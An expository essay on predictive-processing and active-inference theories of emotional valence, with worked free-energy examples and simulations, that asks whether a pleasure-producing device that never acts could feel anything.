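# Valence in predictive processing and active inference, and whether it requires a model of one's own actions

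## Valence, prediction and the idea of a device that only feels pleasure

Valence is how good or bad a feeling feels. Relief and pride have positive valence, and nausea and grief have negative valence. Psychologists commonly treat it as a dimension on which any feeling can be placed, from very unpleasant through neutral to very pleasant. Philosophers discuss much the same thing when they use the word "pleasure" broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Pleasure* (2005) says that pleasure includes all our feeling good, and compares this to psychologists' distinction between positive and negative affect.

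It is disputable whether pleasures and pains fall on a single scale. Ole Martin Moen observes in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* that our intuitions conflict, since pleasures and pains seem to belong together and to be rankable on one scale, but also seem not to. A hot bath and a finished proof, for example, share no obvious sensation. Moen's solution, dimensionalism, treats pleasure and pain as opposite sides of one hedonic dimension along which experiences vary. Theories that explain valence by prediction tend to need something like this, because they identify valence with a quantity that has a sign and a size.

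Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, note that researchers apply the word "valence" to events, objects, and facial and bodily expression, as well as to subjective experience. These valences can differ, since a guest may be miserable at a pleasant party. Questions about pleasure concern the valence of experience, and Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024), in *Metacognitive Feelings*, restrict the term in the same way. Their examples include feelings about one's own thinking. Having a word on the tip of one's tongue feels bad, and sensing that one knows an answer feels good, often before the answer comes to mind. The evidence that such states have valence is indirect. In one experiment they describe, people saw sets of three words, some with a hidden link (salt, deep and foam all suggest the sea) and some without. The linked sets produced more activity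 in the muscle used for smiling and more inhibition of the muscle used for frowning.

### Predicting the world and changing it

Several recent theories of valence start from predictive processing, a framework in cognitive science on which the brain works by predicting its sensory input. The idea began as a method of compressing data. As Fernández Velasco and Loev summarise the framework, the brain has a hierarchy of levels, from abstract ones down towards the senses, and each level predicts the activity of the one below. The difference between predicted and received input, called the prediction error, passes back up the hierarchy and corrects the predictions.

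A person can reduce a prediction error in two ways. Someone who expects a warm room and feels cold can revise the belief, concluding that the heating has failed, or act by turning the heating on. The neuroscientist Karl Friston built both into a more general claim, the free-energy principle. *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a mathematical statement about any system that interacts with its surroundings across a boundary, including organelles, organisms and societies. Such systems minimise a quantity called variational free energy, either by changing their beliefs to fit the data or by acting to make the data fit their beliefs. Active inference is the modelling framework that treats perception and action together in this way.

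A principle that covers organelles cannot by itself identify which systems feel something, and its proponents mostly accept this. Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024) state in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* that active inference is not in itself a theory of consciousness, and that creatures without consciousness might behave in accordance with it. A theory of valence based on active inference therefore needs the further claim that a particular quantity in the model is, or underlies, how good or bad things feel. Identifying the candidate quantities requires the mathematics.

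### Free energy and a wet pavement

A generative model is a system's probabilistic model of how its sensory inputs come about. It combines a prior, which is how likely each hidden cause is before any input arrives, with a likelihood, which is how likely each input is given each cause. Suppose a person looks out of the window in the morning to see whether it rained overnight. She gives rain a prior probability of 0.3. The probability of wet pavement is 0.9 if it rained and 0.2 if it did not, because street cleaners may have wet it.

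She sees wet pavement. Under her model, the total probability of that sight is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Surprise, in the technical sense, is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, which is 0.89 nats (the unit of information used with natural logarithms). It is not the feeling of being startled. An input the model treats as certain has zero surprise, and surprise grows without limit as the input becomes less probable.

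With two possible causes the sum is trivial. With the enormous number of causes that might lie behind a real sensory input it becomes intractable, so the theory substitutes a quantity that a system can compute, variational free energy, written F. Let *s* stand for the hidden cause, *o* for the observed input, *p* for the generative model and *q* for the system's current belief about the cause. F is the average, under the belief *q*, of ln *q*(*s*) − ln *p*(*o*, *s*). Whyte and colleagues give two standard ways of splitting it up:

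F = D[*q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s* | *o*)] + (−ln *p*(*o*)), or divergence plus surprise

F = D[*q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s*)] − E[ln *p*(*o* | *s*)], or complexity minus accuracy

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. E is an average under *q*. In the first line, D measures the gap between the current belief and the posterior, the correct Bayesian conclusion. Because D cannot be negative, F is an upper bound on surprise. A system that does not already know the posterior can use the second line, where complexity is how far the belief has moved from the prior and accuracy is how well the belief accounts for the input.

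The table gives the figures for three beliefs that the person at the window might hold after seeing the wet pavement.

| Belief that it rained | Divergence | Surprise | Complexity | Accuracy | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (no change) | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0 | −1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.66 (Bayesian update) | 0 | 0.89 | 0.27 | −0.62 | 0.89 |
| 1.00 (certainty) | 0.42 | 0.89 | 1.20 | −0.11 | 1.31 |

(The two entries of 0.27 are different quantities that round to the same value.) If she keeps her prior, F is 1.16. If she moves to 0.66, which is 0.27 divided by 0.41, the divergence is zero and F falls to 0.89, which equals the surprise and is the lowest value any belief can give. The last row shows why complexity matters. Certainty that it rained explains the wet pavement best, but it adds more complexity than accuracy, so F ends up higher than if she had ignored the evidence. A system that maximized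 only accuracy would fit its beliefs to the noise in its input.

Surprise stays at 0.89 in every row because changing her beliefs doesn't change what she has already seen. Only a change in the input could change the surprise, and in the second decomposition the input appears only in the accuracy term. Joffily and Coricelli conclude that action affects accuracy but not complexity, so an agent that acts to reduce F does so by raising accuracy.

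Suppose she goes out with a mop, dries the pavement, and looks again with her belief still at 0.3. Complexity remains zero, accuracy rises from −1.16 to −0.85, and F falls to 0.85, so she has reduced free energy without learning anything. However, her generative model contains rain and street cleaners but no mop. If she now updates on the dry pavement by the same rule, the probability of rain drops to 0.05, which is absurd because she dried the pavement herself. To avoid this mistake, she needs a model that includes her mopping among the causes of what she sees. An agent can therefore reduce free energy by acting, even if it has no representation of its actions, but the inferences it then makes may be bad.

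When all the probabilities in the model follow bell curves, the free energy F reduces to a sum of squared prediction errors, each divided by its variance, plus terms that depend only on the variances. The inverse of the variance is the precision, which the glossary in *From Representation to Enactment* (2025) describes as the confidence attached to a prediction or an error. A reading from a good thermometer has high precision and changes the temperature estimate a lot, while a reading from a faulty one barely changes it. Precision also applies to plans, where it means how firmly an agent relies on its assessment of what to do.

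### Why acting needs a forecast

The woman at the window could compute F because she could see the pavement. Suppose instead that she is still in bed, deciding whether to get up and look. She has no observation of the pavement to score yet. Her model gives a probability of 0.41 that it will be wet and 0.59 that it will be dry, so to assess getting up she has to average over both outcomes, and then assess staying in bed the same way. Unlike perception, which explains an input that has already arrived, choosing requires her to predict future inputs that depend on what she chooses.

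In active inference, a policy is a possible course of action represented in the generative model, either a single step or a long sequence. Each policy receives a score called expected free energy, written G, and lower is better. G includes risk, which is high when the policy's likely outcomes differ from the outcomes the agent prefers. It also includes ambiguity, which is high when the expected observations would reveal little about the actual state of the world. In a dark room, for example, a policy that begins by turning on the light scores better because it reduces ambiguity. Whyte and colleagues add a term for novelty, which rewards policies that would teach the agent something about how its world works. A policy can therefore score well because it leads to a preferred outcome or because it reduces uncertainty. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) relates these two sides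 of G to Bayesian decision theory and the optimal design of experiments.

This scheme represents preferences without a separate reward signal. The model assigns high probability to the observations that suit the kind of creature it belongs to, such as a normal body temperature, and the agent then infers which course of action would most plausibly bring them about. Joffily and Coricelli remark that expected states take the place of desired ones, which has the awkward implication that a rabbit expecting to visit foxes would seek them out and die early. Without a reward signal, a theorist also has to explain good and bad feeling in some other way, and Joffily and Coricelli do so by the rate at which F falls.

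Movement and the modelling of one's actions are separate in this framework. A reflex is movement without a policy. According to Whyte and colleagues, a reflex arc needs only F, because the body has a set point and the response brings the input back to it without comparing alternatives. A system can also have policies without having muscles. When an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, people usually see the two pictures in alternation, which is called binocular rivalry. Whyte and colleagues describe a simulation of this in which the agent's only options are to attend to one picture or the other. While it attends to the first, its uncertainty about the second builds up until attending to the second becomes the better policy, and it switches. These are covert actions, meaning modelled choices that change only internal processing. The model fits the finding that rivalry slows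 down when people attend elsewhere, but the simulation does not show that human rivalry works this way.

### Hedonium

The question of whether pleasure needs any of this also arises outside neuroscience, in a thought experiment about the far future. Carl Shulman introduced the word "hedonium" in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), a post on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium. He was writing about hedonistic utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total of pleasure minus pain. He argued that living things produce pleasure at a very low density compared with what technology might one day allow. Hedonium would be computronium, the most efficient computing hardware that physics permits, optimised to yield as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. If a civilisation devoted even a modest share of a galaxy's resources to it, the pleasures of all the animals on Earth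 would be negligible in comparison.

Shulman's argument depends on separating pleasure from its function. In animals, pleasure and pain help to steer behaviour towards survival and reproduction, and their intensities reflect what was at stake for the animals' ancestors. In hedonium, he writes, pleasure "is set to maximum, not allocated to solve a control problem". A commenter objected that pain seems much easier to induce than pleasure, since stimulating peripheral nerves is enough. Shulman replied that evolution had reasons to wire animals this way that need not apply to artificial minds. His reply is reasonable if valence is a state that evolution happened to use for control. But if valence consists in some aspect of control, there may be nothing to set to maximum without a control problem. Shulman leaves room for this, since he allows that pain and pleasure may involve connections to decision-making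 and memory, and claims only that any such requirement would be the same for both.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this reduction further in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reproduced on the quotation page *Hedonium*. He imagines an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is pleasure and which, for efficiency, leaves out every mental faculty that pleasure does not need. It might simulate reward circuitry alone, without memory, sensory perception, executive function or language. Bostrom adds that the machine takes only shortcuts that leave pleasure intact by its own definition. The difficulty is whether that definition is right. Executive function includes weighing possible actions, and whether a designer can remove it without removing the pleasure depends on which theory of valence is true.

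A non-acting generator is a hypothetical device that is built to produce pleasure and sends no output to the world. Whether it could feel pleasure depends on what valence requires. If a system must move to feel good or bad, the generator feels nothing. If a system must instead have a model of its own possible actions, perhaps including covert ones, the generator might feel pleasure, but only if it can choose between internal options, such as where to direct its attention. If neither is necessary, the generator's inactivity doesn't rule out pleasure, though something else might, such as its lack of a body to regulate.

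Whether valence requires a model of one's own actions depends partly on how a theorist defines it. A definition in terms of confidence in one's plans plainly requires such a model, whereas a definition in terms of F appears not to, because F requires no policies. But felt valence must be conscious, and consciousness may require a model of action even if the definition of valence does not. Whyte and colleagues propose that a belief becomes conscious, in humans and in animals with similar brains, when it can inform a choice among policies, whether or not any choice takes place. They are agnostic about whether this condition holds for systems very unlike us, which would certainly include a generator that does not act.

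None of the evidence bears directly on a device that only feels pleasure. Formal models and simulations show exactly what a definition of valence entails, including whether policies appear in the equations, but naming a variable valence does not make it a feeling. Experiments test the definitions by comparing people's reports of how they feel with quantities such as prediction error. The participants can all act and plan, however, so a correlation in them may not reveal what a creature without plans would feel. Clinical cases come closer to separating action, planning and feeling, because paralysis can take away movement and brain damage can take away much of the ability to plan, but researchers then have to infer feeling from patients who may be unable to report it. For a device that has never been able to move or plan, there is only argument from the theories themselves, and its conclusions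 can be no more certain than those theories.

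## Valence as the rate at which free energy falls

The idea that feeling good means making progress is older than the free-energy principle. In 1990 the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier proposed a version based on control theory, the engineering study of feedback. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting and turns on the heating if the room is too cold. Carver and Scheier thought that people pursue goals similarly, by comparing their situation with the one they want and acting to reduce the discrepancy. They proposed that a second feedback loop measures how fast the discrepancy is shrinking and compares that speed with a reference value. In their account, progress faster than the reference feels good, and slower progress feels bad.

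On this account, the distance to the goal doesn't matter in itself. *Are all feelings affective?*, a philosophical discussion, gives the example of a novice who improves faster than she expected and may feel better on reaching her goal than an expert whose progress was steady. The account also explains why most bodily movements, such as reaching for a cup, produce little feeling, since they normally go as expected. Acceleration has its own effect. Athletes who break several records within days feel exhilaration because their progress is speeding up unexpectedly, and an unexpected slowing produces a sinking feeling. The discussion offers all this as an untested speculation about why some feelings are warm and others cold. It adds that the strongest cases, such as a child's growing passion for a school subject or dread of it, develop too slowly to observe easily in an experiment.

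For Carver and Scheier, a system feels good or bad only if it is pursuing a goal, because the second loop measures how fast the first is making progress toward one.

### The definition

Joffily and Coricelli keep the idea of progress but remove the goal. They define the valence of an agent's state at time *t* as −F′(*t*), where F is variational free energy and F′ is its first derivative, or rate of change. Valence is therefore positive when F is falling and negative when F is rising. When F reduces to squared prediction errors, an agent feels good while its errors are shrinking. The rate of change is compared with zero rather than with an expected rate, so even a very slow fall in F counts as good.

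The free-energy principle doesn't imply this definition. Joffily and Coricelli adopt it to reconcile the principle's claim that living things minimise F with the traditional view that humans approach pleasure and avoid pain. The arithmetic is in their favour. Valence added up over a period equals the amount by which F fell in that period, so an agent that seeks the most pleasure from a given starting point will also seek the lowest final F. (It follows too that if F rises and then returns to its starting value, the total is zero.)

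The definition needs an interval over which to measure the change. When the woman at the window accepted that it had probably rained, her F fell from 1.16 to 0.89 nats, so her valence was positive while she was changing her mind. But suppose she had seen dry pavement the day before, which is less surprising under her model, at 0.53 nats. Her F then rose from 0.53 to 0.89 from one day to the next, so her valence over that day was negative. It is unclear which interval should matter for feeling. In their simulation, Joffily and Coricelli measure F once per input, after the agent has updated its beliefs, and take the difference from the previous value.

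Valence depends only on change in F, so constant F is neutral at any level. A traveller who understands nothing of the language around her has high F, but her valence is neutral as long as her understanding stays the same. Joffily and Coricelli accept this and use it to distinguish valence from value. In the free-energy framework, value is high when an agent occupies states of low surprise, so an agent can be in a high-value state and still have neutral valence. They cite the philosopher Aaron Ben-Ze'ev, who holds that emotion responds to changes in our level of stimulation rather than to the level we are used to. They also point to magic tricks and jokes, where in their view the greatest pleasure comes at the moment of understanding, as surprise drops from high to low.

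Such cases are suggestive, but others fit the definition less well. Repeated exposure to a neutral stimulus makes people like it, an effect that *Are all feelings affective?* traces to the growing ease of perceiving it. Falling F would also explain this effect. Once the stimulus is fully familiar, however, F stops falling and the pleasure should stop, yet people still enjoy songs they know by heart. Steady pain is a bigger problem for the theory, because a toothache that stays equally intense all afternoon is still unpleasant even though it isn't getting worse. Joffily and Coricelli allow for lasting good or bad feeling through a separate quantity, mood, but they describe mood as lacking a clear object, and a toothache has one. A defender could argue that the pain keeps producing new errors at some level of the model, so F never settles. That might be true, but F would have to keep rising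 all afternoon for the valence to stay negative.

### Hope, fear and relief from two derivatives

Earlier cognitive theories distinguished emotions by what a person wants and how certain she is. Joffily and Coricelli give the example of Lucia, who is waiting for a train and wants it to be on time. If she is certain that it is, she is happy, and if she is uncertain, she hopes. If she feared it would be late and then learns that it won't be, she is relieved. Philosophers call emotions like happiness factive, because they involve firm belief that something is the case, and emotions like hope and fear epistemic, because they involve uncertainty.

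Joffily and Coricelli replace wanting and certainty with the first and second derivatives of free energy, F. The first, F′, is its rate of change, and the second, F″, measures whether that change is speeding up or slowing down.

| Emotion | Valence | F′ | F″ | What F is doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope | positive | negative | negative | falling faster and faster |
| Happiness | positive | negative | positive | falling slower and slower |
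| Fear | negative | positive | positive | rising faster and faster |
| Unhappiness | negative | positive | negative | rising slower and slower |
| Relief | positive | just below zero | negative | turning from a rise to a fall |
| Disappointment | negative | just above zero | positive | turning from a fall to a rise |
| Neutral surprise | neutral | zero | zero | staying constant |

Suppose that F takes the values 1.0, 1.2, 1.8, 2.1, 2.0, 1.5, 1.3, 1.3 and 1.3 at successive moments. The rise from 1.2 to 1.8 is larger than the one before it, so the agent is afraid. The rise to 2.1 is smaller, and fear gives way to unhappiness. F then drops slightly to 2.0, and the agent feels relief. It feels hope when F drops faster, to 1.5, and happiness when F drops more slowly, to 1.3. When F has stayed at 1.3 for long enough, the agent is neutral. The agent has to pass through relief to get from a negative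 to a positive emotion, because F′ has to cross zero to change from positive to negative.

The scheme is neat, but it relies heavily on its names for the emotions. Since valence is −F′, the agent in this example feels better while it hopes (0.5) than while it is happy (0.2), and the state labeled happiness is always a positive feeling that is fading. Joffily and Coricelli call the labels tentative and say it is still unclear which psychological dimension the second derivative corresponds to.

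In ordinary usage, hope and fear also concern the future, as when Lucia hopes that her train will be on time. The equations describe only how F is changing now, so we need a separate assumption to say that an agent whose F is falling ever faster hopes for a state of lower F soon. An agent can therefore satisfy the definition of hope without representing the future, let alone a future that depends on its own choices.

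### Good and bad at the same time

Joffily and Coricelli calculate free energy separately for each level of the model, from the physical causes of sensations up to more abstract matters, so each level has its own valence. One stimulus can therefore be good at one level and bad at another at the same time.

They use this to explain pleasant surprises, which their definition seems to rule out because it makes the fulfilment of expectations always positive and their violation always negative. Their example is an old friend who moved to a distant city years ago and suddenly appears at the door. The visit violates expectations at the levels that deal with people's physical whereabouts, which is unpleasant, but at higher levels it fulfils an expectation of being close to people one loves, which is pleasant. An expected injury is the reverse case. When a pedestrian watches a cyclist heading straight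 for her, her predictions about moving bodies are confirmed, which is pleasant at that level, but her expectation of walking safely down the street is badly violated.

The same distinction between levels separates fear from anxiety. When someone with a phobia sees a spider, their expectations are violated at the physical level, and a violation at a more abstract level grows rapidly as a bite becomes more probable. In anxiety, the physical surroundings are as usual and only the abstract violation grows, which might explain why anxious people find it hard to say what they are afraid of.

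Joffily and Coricelli themselves raise the worry that their theory could explain any feeling and so could not be falsified. They suggest testing it with a particular generative model, by fitting the model to a person's behaviour in a task, computing F from it, and checking whether F's rate of change correlates with how the person reports feeling. This is reasonable, provided that the experimenter fixes the levels in advance. In the example of the friend, they assigned the pleasant part to a higher level already knowing that such visits are pleasant. They also give no formula for combining the levels into one overall feeling. They suspect that the experience of surprise depends more on lower levels and that of valence on higher ones, but they leave the question to later experiments.

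### What valence does for a learner

For Joffily and Coricelli, valence has a job, which is to tell an agent how much to trust what it already believes. If F is rising, the agent's expectations are failing and the world has probably changed, so it should give more weight to recent evidence. If F is falling, its beliefs are working and it should change them less. They write this as

ln σ̂ = ln σ + λF′ − τ

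where σ is the agent's uncertainty about some state of the world, expressed as a variance, and σ̂ is that uncertainty after the emotional adjustment. The parameter λ is the agent's sensitivity to its own valence and is never negative. The parameter τ is mood, with negative values for low mood.

Suppose that λ is 0.8, τ is −0.13 and the agent's uncertainty is 0.5. If F has just risen by 0.5, the adjustment multiplies uncertainty by about 1.7, to 0.85. If F has just fallen by the same amount, the multiplier is about 0.76 and uncertainty drops to 0.38. Now suppose the agent sees a slot machine pay out when it thought a payout was as likely as not. In the model that Joffily and Coricelli use, the agent raises its estimate of the probability of a payout from 0.5 to about 0.59 if F had risen, but only to about 0.54 if F had fallen, so it learns roughly twice as much from the same event when it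 has just felt bad.

Mood works in the same way but does not depend on F. An agent in a low mood is always less sure of its beliefs and gives too much weight to recent inputs, while one in a high mood relies too much on past ones. Joffily and Coricelli connect the extremes with depression and mania, and predict that performance in tracking a changing environment will follow an inverted U as mood rises. Improving people's mood should therefore help those below the best level for the task and hinder those above it. In their simulations, the best level is somewhat negative.

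### Three hundred and twenty outcomes from a slot machine

To test the learning rule, Joffily and Coricelli simulated two agents that estimate how likely a slot machine is to pay $1 rather than nothing. Both receive the same 320 outcomes in three stages. For the first 100 the probability of a payout is 0.5. For the next 120 it switches between 0.9 and 0.1 every 20 outcomes. The last stage repeats the first 100 outcomes in the same order.

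One agent, which follows a scheme by Mathys and colleagues, explicitly estimates volatility (how fast the machine's tendency to pay is changing) and learns faster when that estimate is high. Its settings (0.5 for how far volatility can drift, 1.4 for how strongly volatility affects learning, and −2.2 for a constant baseline) reproduce the earlier results. The other agent has a simpler model, which falsely assumes that the tendency to pay never changes, and relies on valence and mood to correct the resulting errors.

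With λ and τ both at zero, the simpler agent fails because it has almost stopped learning by the time the machine starts to change. Each outcome adds to its evidence, so its uncertainty shrinks from 1 to about 0.04 over the first hundred outcomes. It ends up believing the probability is 0.5 throughout. With τ at −0.13 and λ still at zero, it tracks the changes about as well as the volatility-estimating agent. It is steadier in the final stage, when the volatility-estimating agent has raised its estimate of volatility and becomes more erratic on outcomes it had already seen. With λ also set to 0.8, the simpler agent follows the switches more closely still, and its uncertainty rises after negative valence and falls after positive valence.

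Joffily and Coricelli conclude that the simpler agent, with two hidden states and two parameters, matches the other, which has three of each. This is true, but mood alone is enough for the match, and mood in this model is a constant unrelated to changes in F. It multiplies the agent's uncertainty by about 1.14 before every outcome, which keeps the agent from becoming overconfident. Valence proper improves the tracking of sudden switches. The simulation therefore supports the claim that a signal like −F′ would be useful to a learner, but gives no evidence that feelings consist of such a signal.

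They also ran the scenario 100 times, with λ at 0.4 and τ at −0.13, and measured the agent's uncertainty after each kind of emotion. During the low-volatility stages, mean uncertainty was 0.68 after hope or fear and 0.58 after happiness or unhappiness. During the volatile stage, the figures were 1.07 and 0.69. So hope and fear, the epistemic emotions, go with greater uncertainty, as philosophers have long held, although uncertainty is not part of their definitions. This agreement is not fully independent, because the measured uncertainty is the adjusted value σ̂, which already depends on valence through the learning rule. Mood also accounts for much of the level of σ̂. With mood alone, the equations would hold σ̂ at about 0.56 for an agent that thinks the two outcomes equally likely.

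### A spectator with feelings

The two agents receive a fixed series of slot-machine outcomes and form beliefs about them, and they cannot stop, bet or walk away. Joffily and Coricelli's general account of free energy includes action, but no equation in the simulation contains an action or a policy. Both agents still have valence. Joffily and Coricelli plot positive and negative valence even for the agent with λ and τ at zero, where it has no effect on anything. The free energy of the agent that estimates volatility also changes from one outcome to the next, and that agent doesn't use this change either.

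The agent also has no preference between a dollar and nothing. The equations treat the two outcomes symmetrically, so swapping them in every trial would leave each valence unchanged. During the volatile stage the agent learns at times that the machine rarely pays. If a dollar then arrives, F jumps and the agent's valence is negative, and when the machine goes back to paying nothing its valence is positive. Few gamblers would feel this way. Joffily and Coricelli could reply, as with the unexpected friend, that a richer agent would have a higher level at which it expects to win, and that the dollar would be pleasant there. But the pleasantness would then depend on the expectations of a higher level that the simulated agent lacks. The account does not connect valence to what the agent wants or could do, a gap that Casper Hesp and colleagues also noted when they later proposed to tie valence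 to confidence in one's plans.

Joffily and Coricelli say that an agent need not estimate or represent its valence, since valence emerges from minimising F. An animal that did represent it, as humans perhaps do, would have one more thing to estimate. They also say that the scheme does not rely on any particular generative model. Valence on this theory thus requires a generative model, a belief that the system updates, and a change in F, all of which a generator that does not act could have.

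### Does a curve-fitting program feel happy?

Many things that nobody regards as feeling anything could also have valence under this definition. Suppose a program estimates a single quantity from a reading of 10, starting at 0 and moving halfway to the reading at each step. If the variance is 1, the part of F that changes is half the squared error, which goes from 50 to 12.5, then to 3.1 and 0.8. F falls by 37.5 nats at the first step, 9.4 at the second and 2.3 at the third. Because F falls by less each time, the program counts as happy from its second step until it converges, and then as neutral. Its first step lowers F by more than a hundred times as much as the woman at the window did when she changed her mind about the rain.

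The same reasoning applies to a spam filter in training, or to any other system whose errors shrink as it learns. If the definition gives a sufficient condition for pleasure, all these systems feel pleasure, and those that start with very bad estimates and correct them quickly feel it most intensely. This seems absurd enough to reject the definition, at least as a sufficient condition.

Some philosophers think that very simple systems have very simple experiences, and they may accept that a spam filter feels slight satisfaction. But the definition gives no reason to call the satisfaction slight, since the filter's figure is 37.5 nats and the woman's is 0.27.

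A more promising reply is that valence must do something. Joffily and Coricelli describe valence as a signal that regulates learning, and in the curve-fitting program the fall in F regulates nothing, since the step size is fixed. Requiring λ to be greater than zero would exclude the program, but it would also exclude the volatility-estimating agent and conflict with their marking valence in an agent for which λ is zero. The requirement would still admit much software. Joffily and Coricelli defend their learning rule by comparing it with standard numerical optimisation methods such as Levenberg–Marquardt regularisation, in which an algorithm adjusts its steps when the quantity it is minimising does not change as expected. Such an algorithm generally takes smaller steps in response, whereas their agent learns faster. If a system feels pleasure whenever changes in its error control how it learns,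 then the curve-fitting routines that scientists run every day feel pleasure.

The restriction could instead concern the kind of system. Joffily and Coricelli write mostly of biological agents, which must keep F low to stay alive, whereas nothing happens to a program whose estimate is wrong. They also remark that predictions about the inside of the body might be especially important targets for emotional regulation, although their equations treat bodily and external signals alike. A theorist could make either survival or bodily prediction a requirement for valence. Valence would then no longer consist in −F′ alone, since the same −F′ would be a feeling in a mouse but not in a computer, and the theorist would have to explain what survival or a body adds. Neither requirement would involve a model of one's own actions, since a creature could meet both by regulating its temperature by reflex.

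Perhaps the best reply is to read the definition more modestly, as an account of what makes a feeling good or bad in a system that has feelings for some other reason. Joffily and Coricelli do not offer a theory of consciousness, and they call their account broadly compatible with one on which predictions about the body are the basis of emotional experience. On this reading, the curve-fitting program is not a counterexample, because it is not conscious and has no feelings that could be good or bad. But then the definition does not settle whether a generator that does not act could feel pleasure. If the generator were conscious and its F were falling, it would feel pleasure even without policies, unless consciousness itself requires policies.

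## Valence as progress faster than expected

*Affective Value in the Predictive Mind* (Van de Cruys, 2017) proposes that the brain learns how fast prediction errors usually shrink in each kind of situation, and that emotions arise when errors shrink noticeably faster or slower than that. This brings back the reference speed that Carver and Scheier included in their theory and Joffily and Coricelli left out. Van de Cruys uses walking as an example. Someone walking down a familiar street constantly corrects small prediction errors about their balance, the kerb and oncoming people, but feels almost nothing about it. If valence were simply the rate at which error falls, the walk should be steadily pleasant.

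Let E(*t*) be the prediction error at moment *t*. The actual reduction is r(*t*) = E(*t* − 1) − E(*t*), and r\*(*t*) is the reduction that the agent has learned to expect. Valence is then

v(*t*) = r(*t*) − r\*(*t*)

Van de Cruys states this in words and leaves open how the brain would compute the expected rate, though he thinks the brain might learn it like any other prediction. A simple method is to move the expected rate part of the way towards the rate just observed, so that r\*(*t* + 1) = r\*(*t*) + αv(*t*), with α between 0 and 1. The table shows an agent with α = 0.5 whose error starts at 100 and who at first expects no progress.

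| Moment | Error | Actual fall | Expected fall | Valence (actual minus expected) | Forecast of the next fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 70 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 60 | 10 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 9.7 |
| 6 | 46 | 4 | 9.7 | −5.7 | 6.8 |
| 7 | 42 | 4 | 6.8 | −2.8 | 5.4 |

The first fall of 10 in error feels good, and the fifth, equally large, feels close to neutral. At moment 6 the error is still falling, but more slowly than the agent expects, so it feels bad. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2017), in *The feeling of grip*, compare someone who finds it easy to talk to a stranger in her second language with someone who has broken a leg. The patient can cross the room on crutches, but he is frustrated because he moves much more slowly than he is used to.

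Each moment's valence changes the expected rate r\* by α times its own size, so total valence over any period equals the change in r\* divided by α. If a person expects the same rate of progress at the end of a year as at the start, her good and bad moments have cancelled out exactly, however much she learned. Van de Cruys accepts something close to this. He denies that such a system aims to maximize pleasant moments, and suggests that shifting the neutral point may keep an agent's feelings within a range. He also says that someone whose expected rate is set too high will feel bad most of the time, even if she is progressing quickly.

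He does not apply the rule to every feeling, however. He thinks a steady rate of progress may produce a diffuse sense of well-being, like the absorbed state that psychologists call flow, while the short episodes we ordinarily call emotions come from departures from the expected rate. This is plausible, but either the rate or the departure from it could then count as valence. At moment 6 the rate is positive and the departure is negative, so it is unclear whether the agent feels good, bad or both.

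### Is valence the rate or a forecast of it?

Van de Cruys holds that valence is the changes in prediction error themselves, not an evaluation that the brain adds to them. These changes can occur in any kind of processing, so a person can enjoy grasping a proof without any signal from the body. He also thinks that a body can be highly aroused with little emotion if the brain predicted the exertion well.

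Fernández Velasco and Loev think this account cannot be right for conscious feeling. On the usual view in predictive processing, people experience the brain's predictions, while prediction errors only correct those predictions and are not themselves conscious. They conclude that felt valence must be a prediction. They identify it with the expected rate of error reduction, which is positive when the brain predicts that errors will fall and negative when it predicts a rise.

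Van de Cruys defines valence as the actual rate of error reduction minus the expected rate, whereas Fernández Velasco and Loev define it as the expected rate itself. The last column of the table shows the difference. At moment 5 the agent is nearly neutral by the first rule, but its forecast of the next fall in error is the highest in the series, so by the second rule its valence is too. The second rule also makes the walk down the street pleasant again, since the walker correctly expects to keep reducing her errors.

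Their example suggests that they want both ideas. They ask the reader to make sense of the sentence "The haystack was important because the cloth ripped", which baffles most people, and then give the hint "parachute". The sentence suddenly becomes easy to understand, the forecast for reading it jumps, and the reader feels better. They stress that the change is unexpected, and say that people experience ease of processing relative to expectation. A forecast measured against a baseline would combine the two rules and restore habituation, though they do not write one down.

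On their account, the brain also uses changes in the heart, gut and other organs as cues to how error will develop, because it has no direct access to how well its own processes are going. In one experiment they describe, people took a recognition test, and on half the trials a vibration too weak to notice ran under the seat as the item appeared. The vibration made them more likely to say they had seen the item before, whether or not they had. This shows that a bodily cue can bias judgements of familiarity, but not that it does so through a forecast of error. The result does fit the idea that feeling is an estimate and can be mistaken. If valence is a forecast, a person can feel that she is about to understand something when she isn't, which is harder to explain if valence is the actual rate at which error falls.

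Van de Cruys cites two patients who felt intense bliss during epileptic seizures starting in the insula, a region of the cortex involved in uncertainty and emotion. One said the bliss resembled an unbroken series of moments of insight, in which everything seemed to support his beliefs. Van de Cruys takes this as a sign that a lack of error matters to bliss and that bliss needs no object. But on his theory, a lack of error is neutral unless something is changing. These cases fit the forecast version better, since a seizure might produce the prediction of rapid progress without any progress.

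### Dark rooms and good puzzles

Critics of the free-energy principle have long asked why an agent that minimises prediction error doesn't find an empty, dark room and stay there, since nothing would surprise it once it had learned the room. Kiverstein and colleagues report the reply of Friston and two co-authors that an agent's model covers its body as well as its surroundings. Creatures like us expect to be warm, fed and healthy, so the hunger and thirst we would soon feel in the dark room would be very surprising.

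Kiverstein and colleagues agree, but they think it is harder to explain why animals play and explore when they are already warm and fed. Expected free energy explains why a mouse in an unfamiliar maze should look around before choosing a path, but they want to know why exploring should also feel good.

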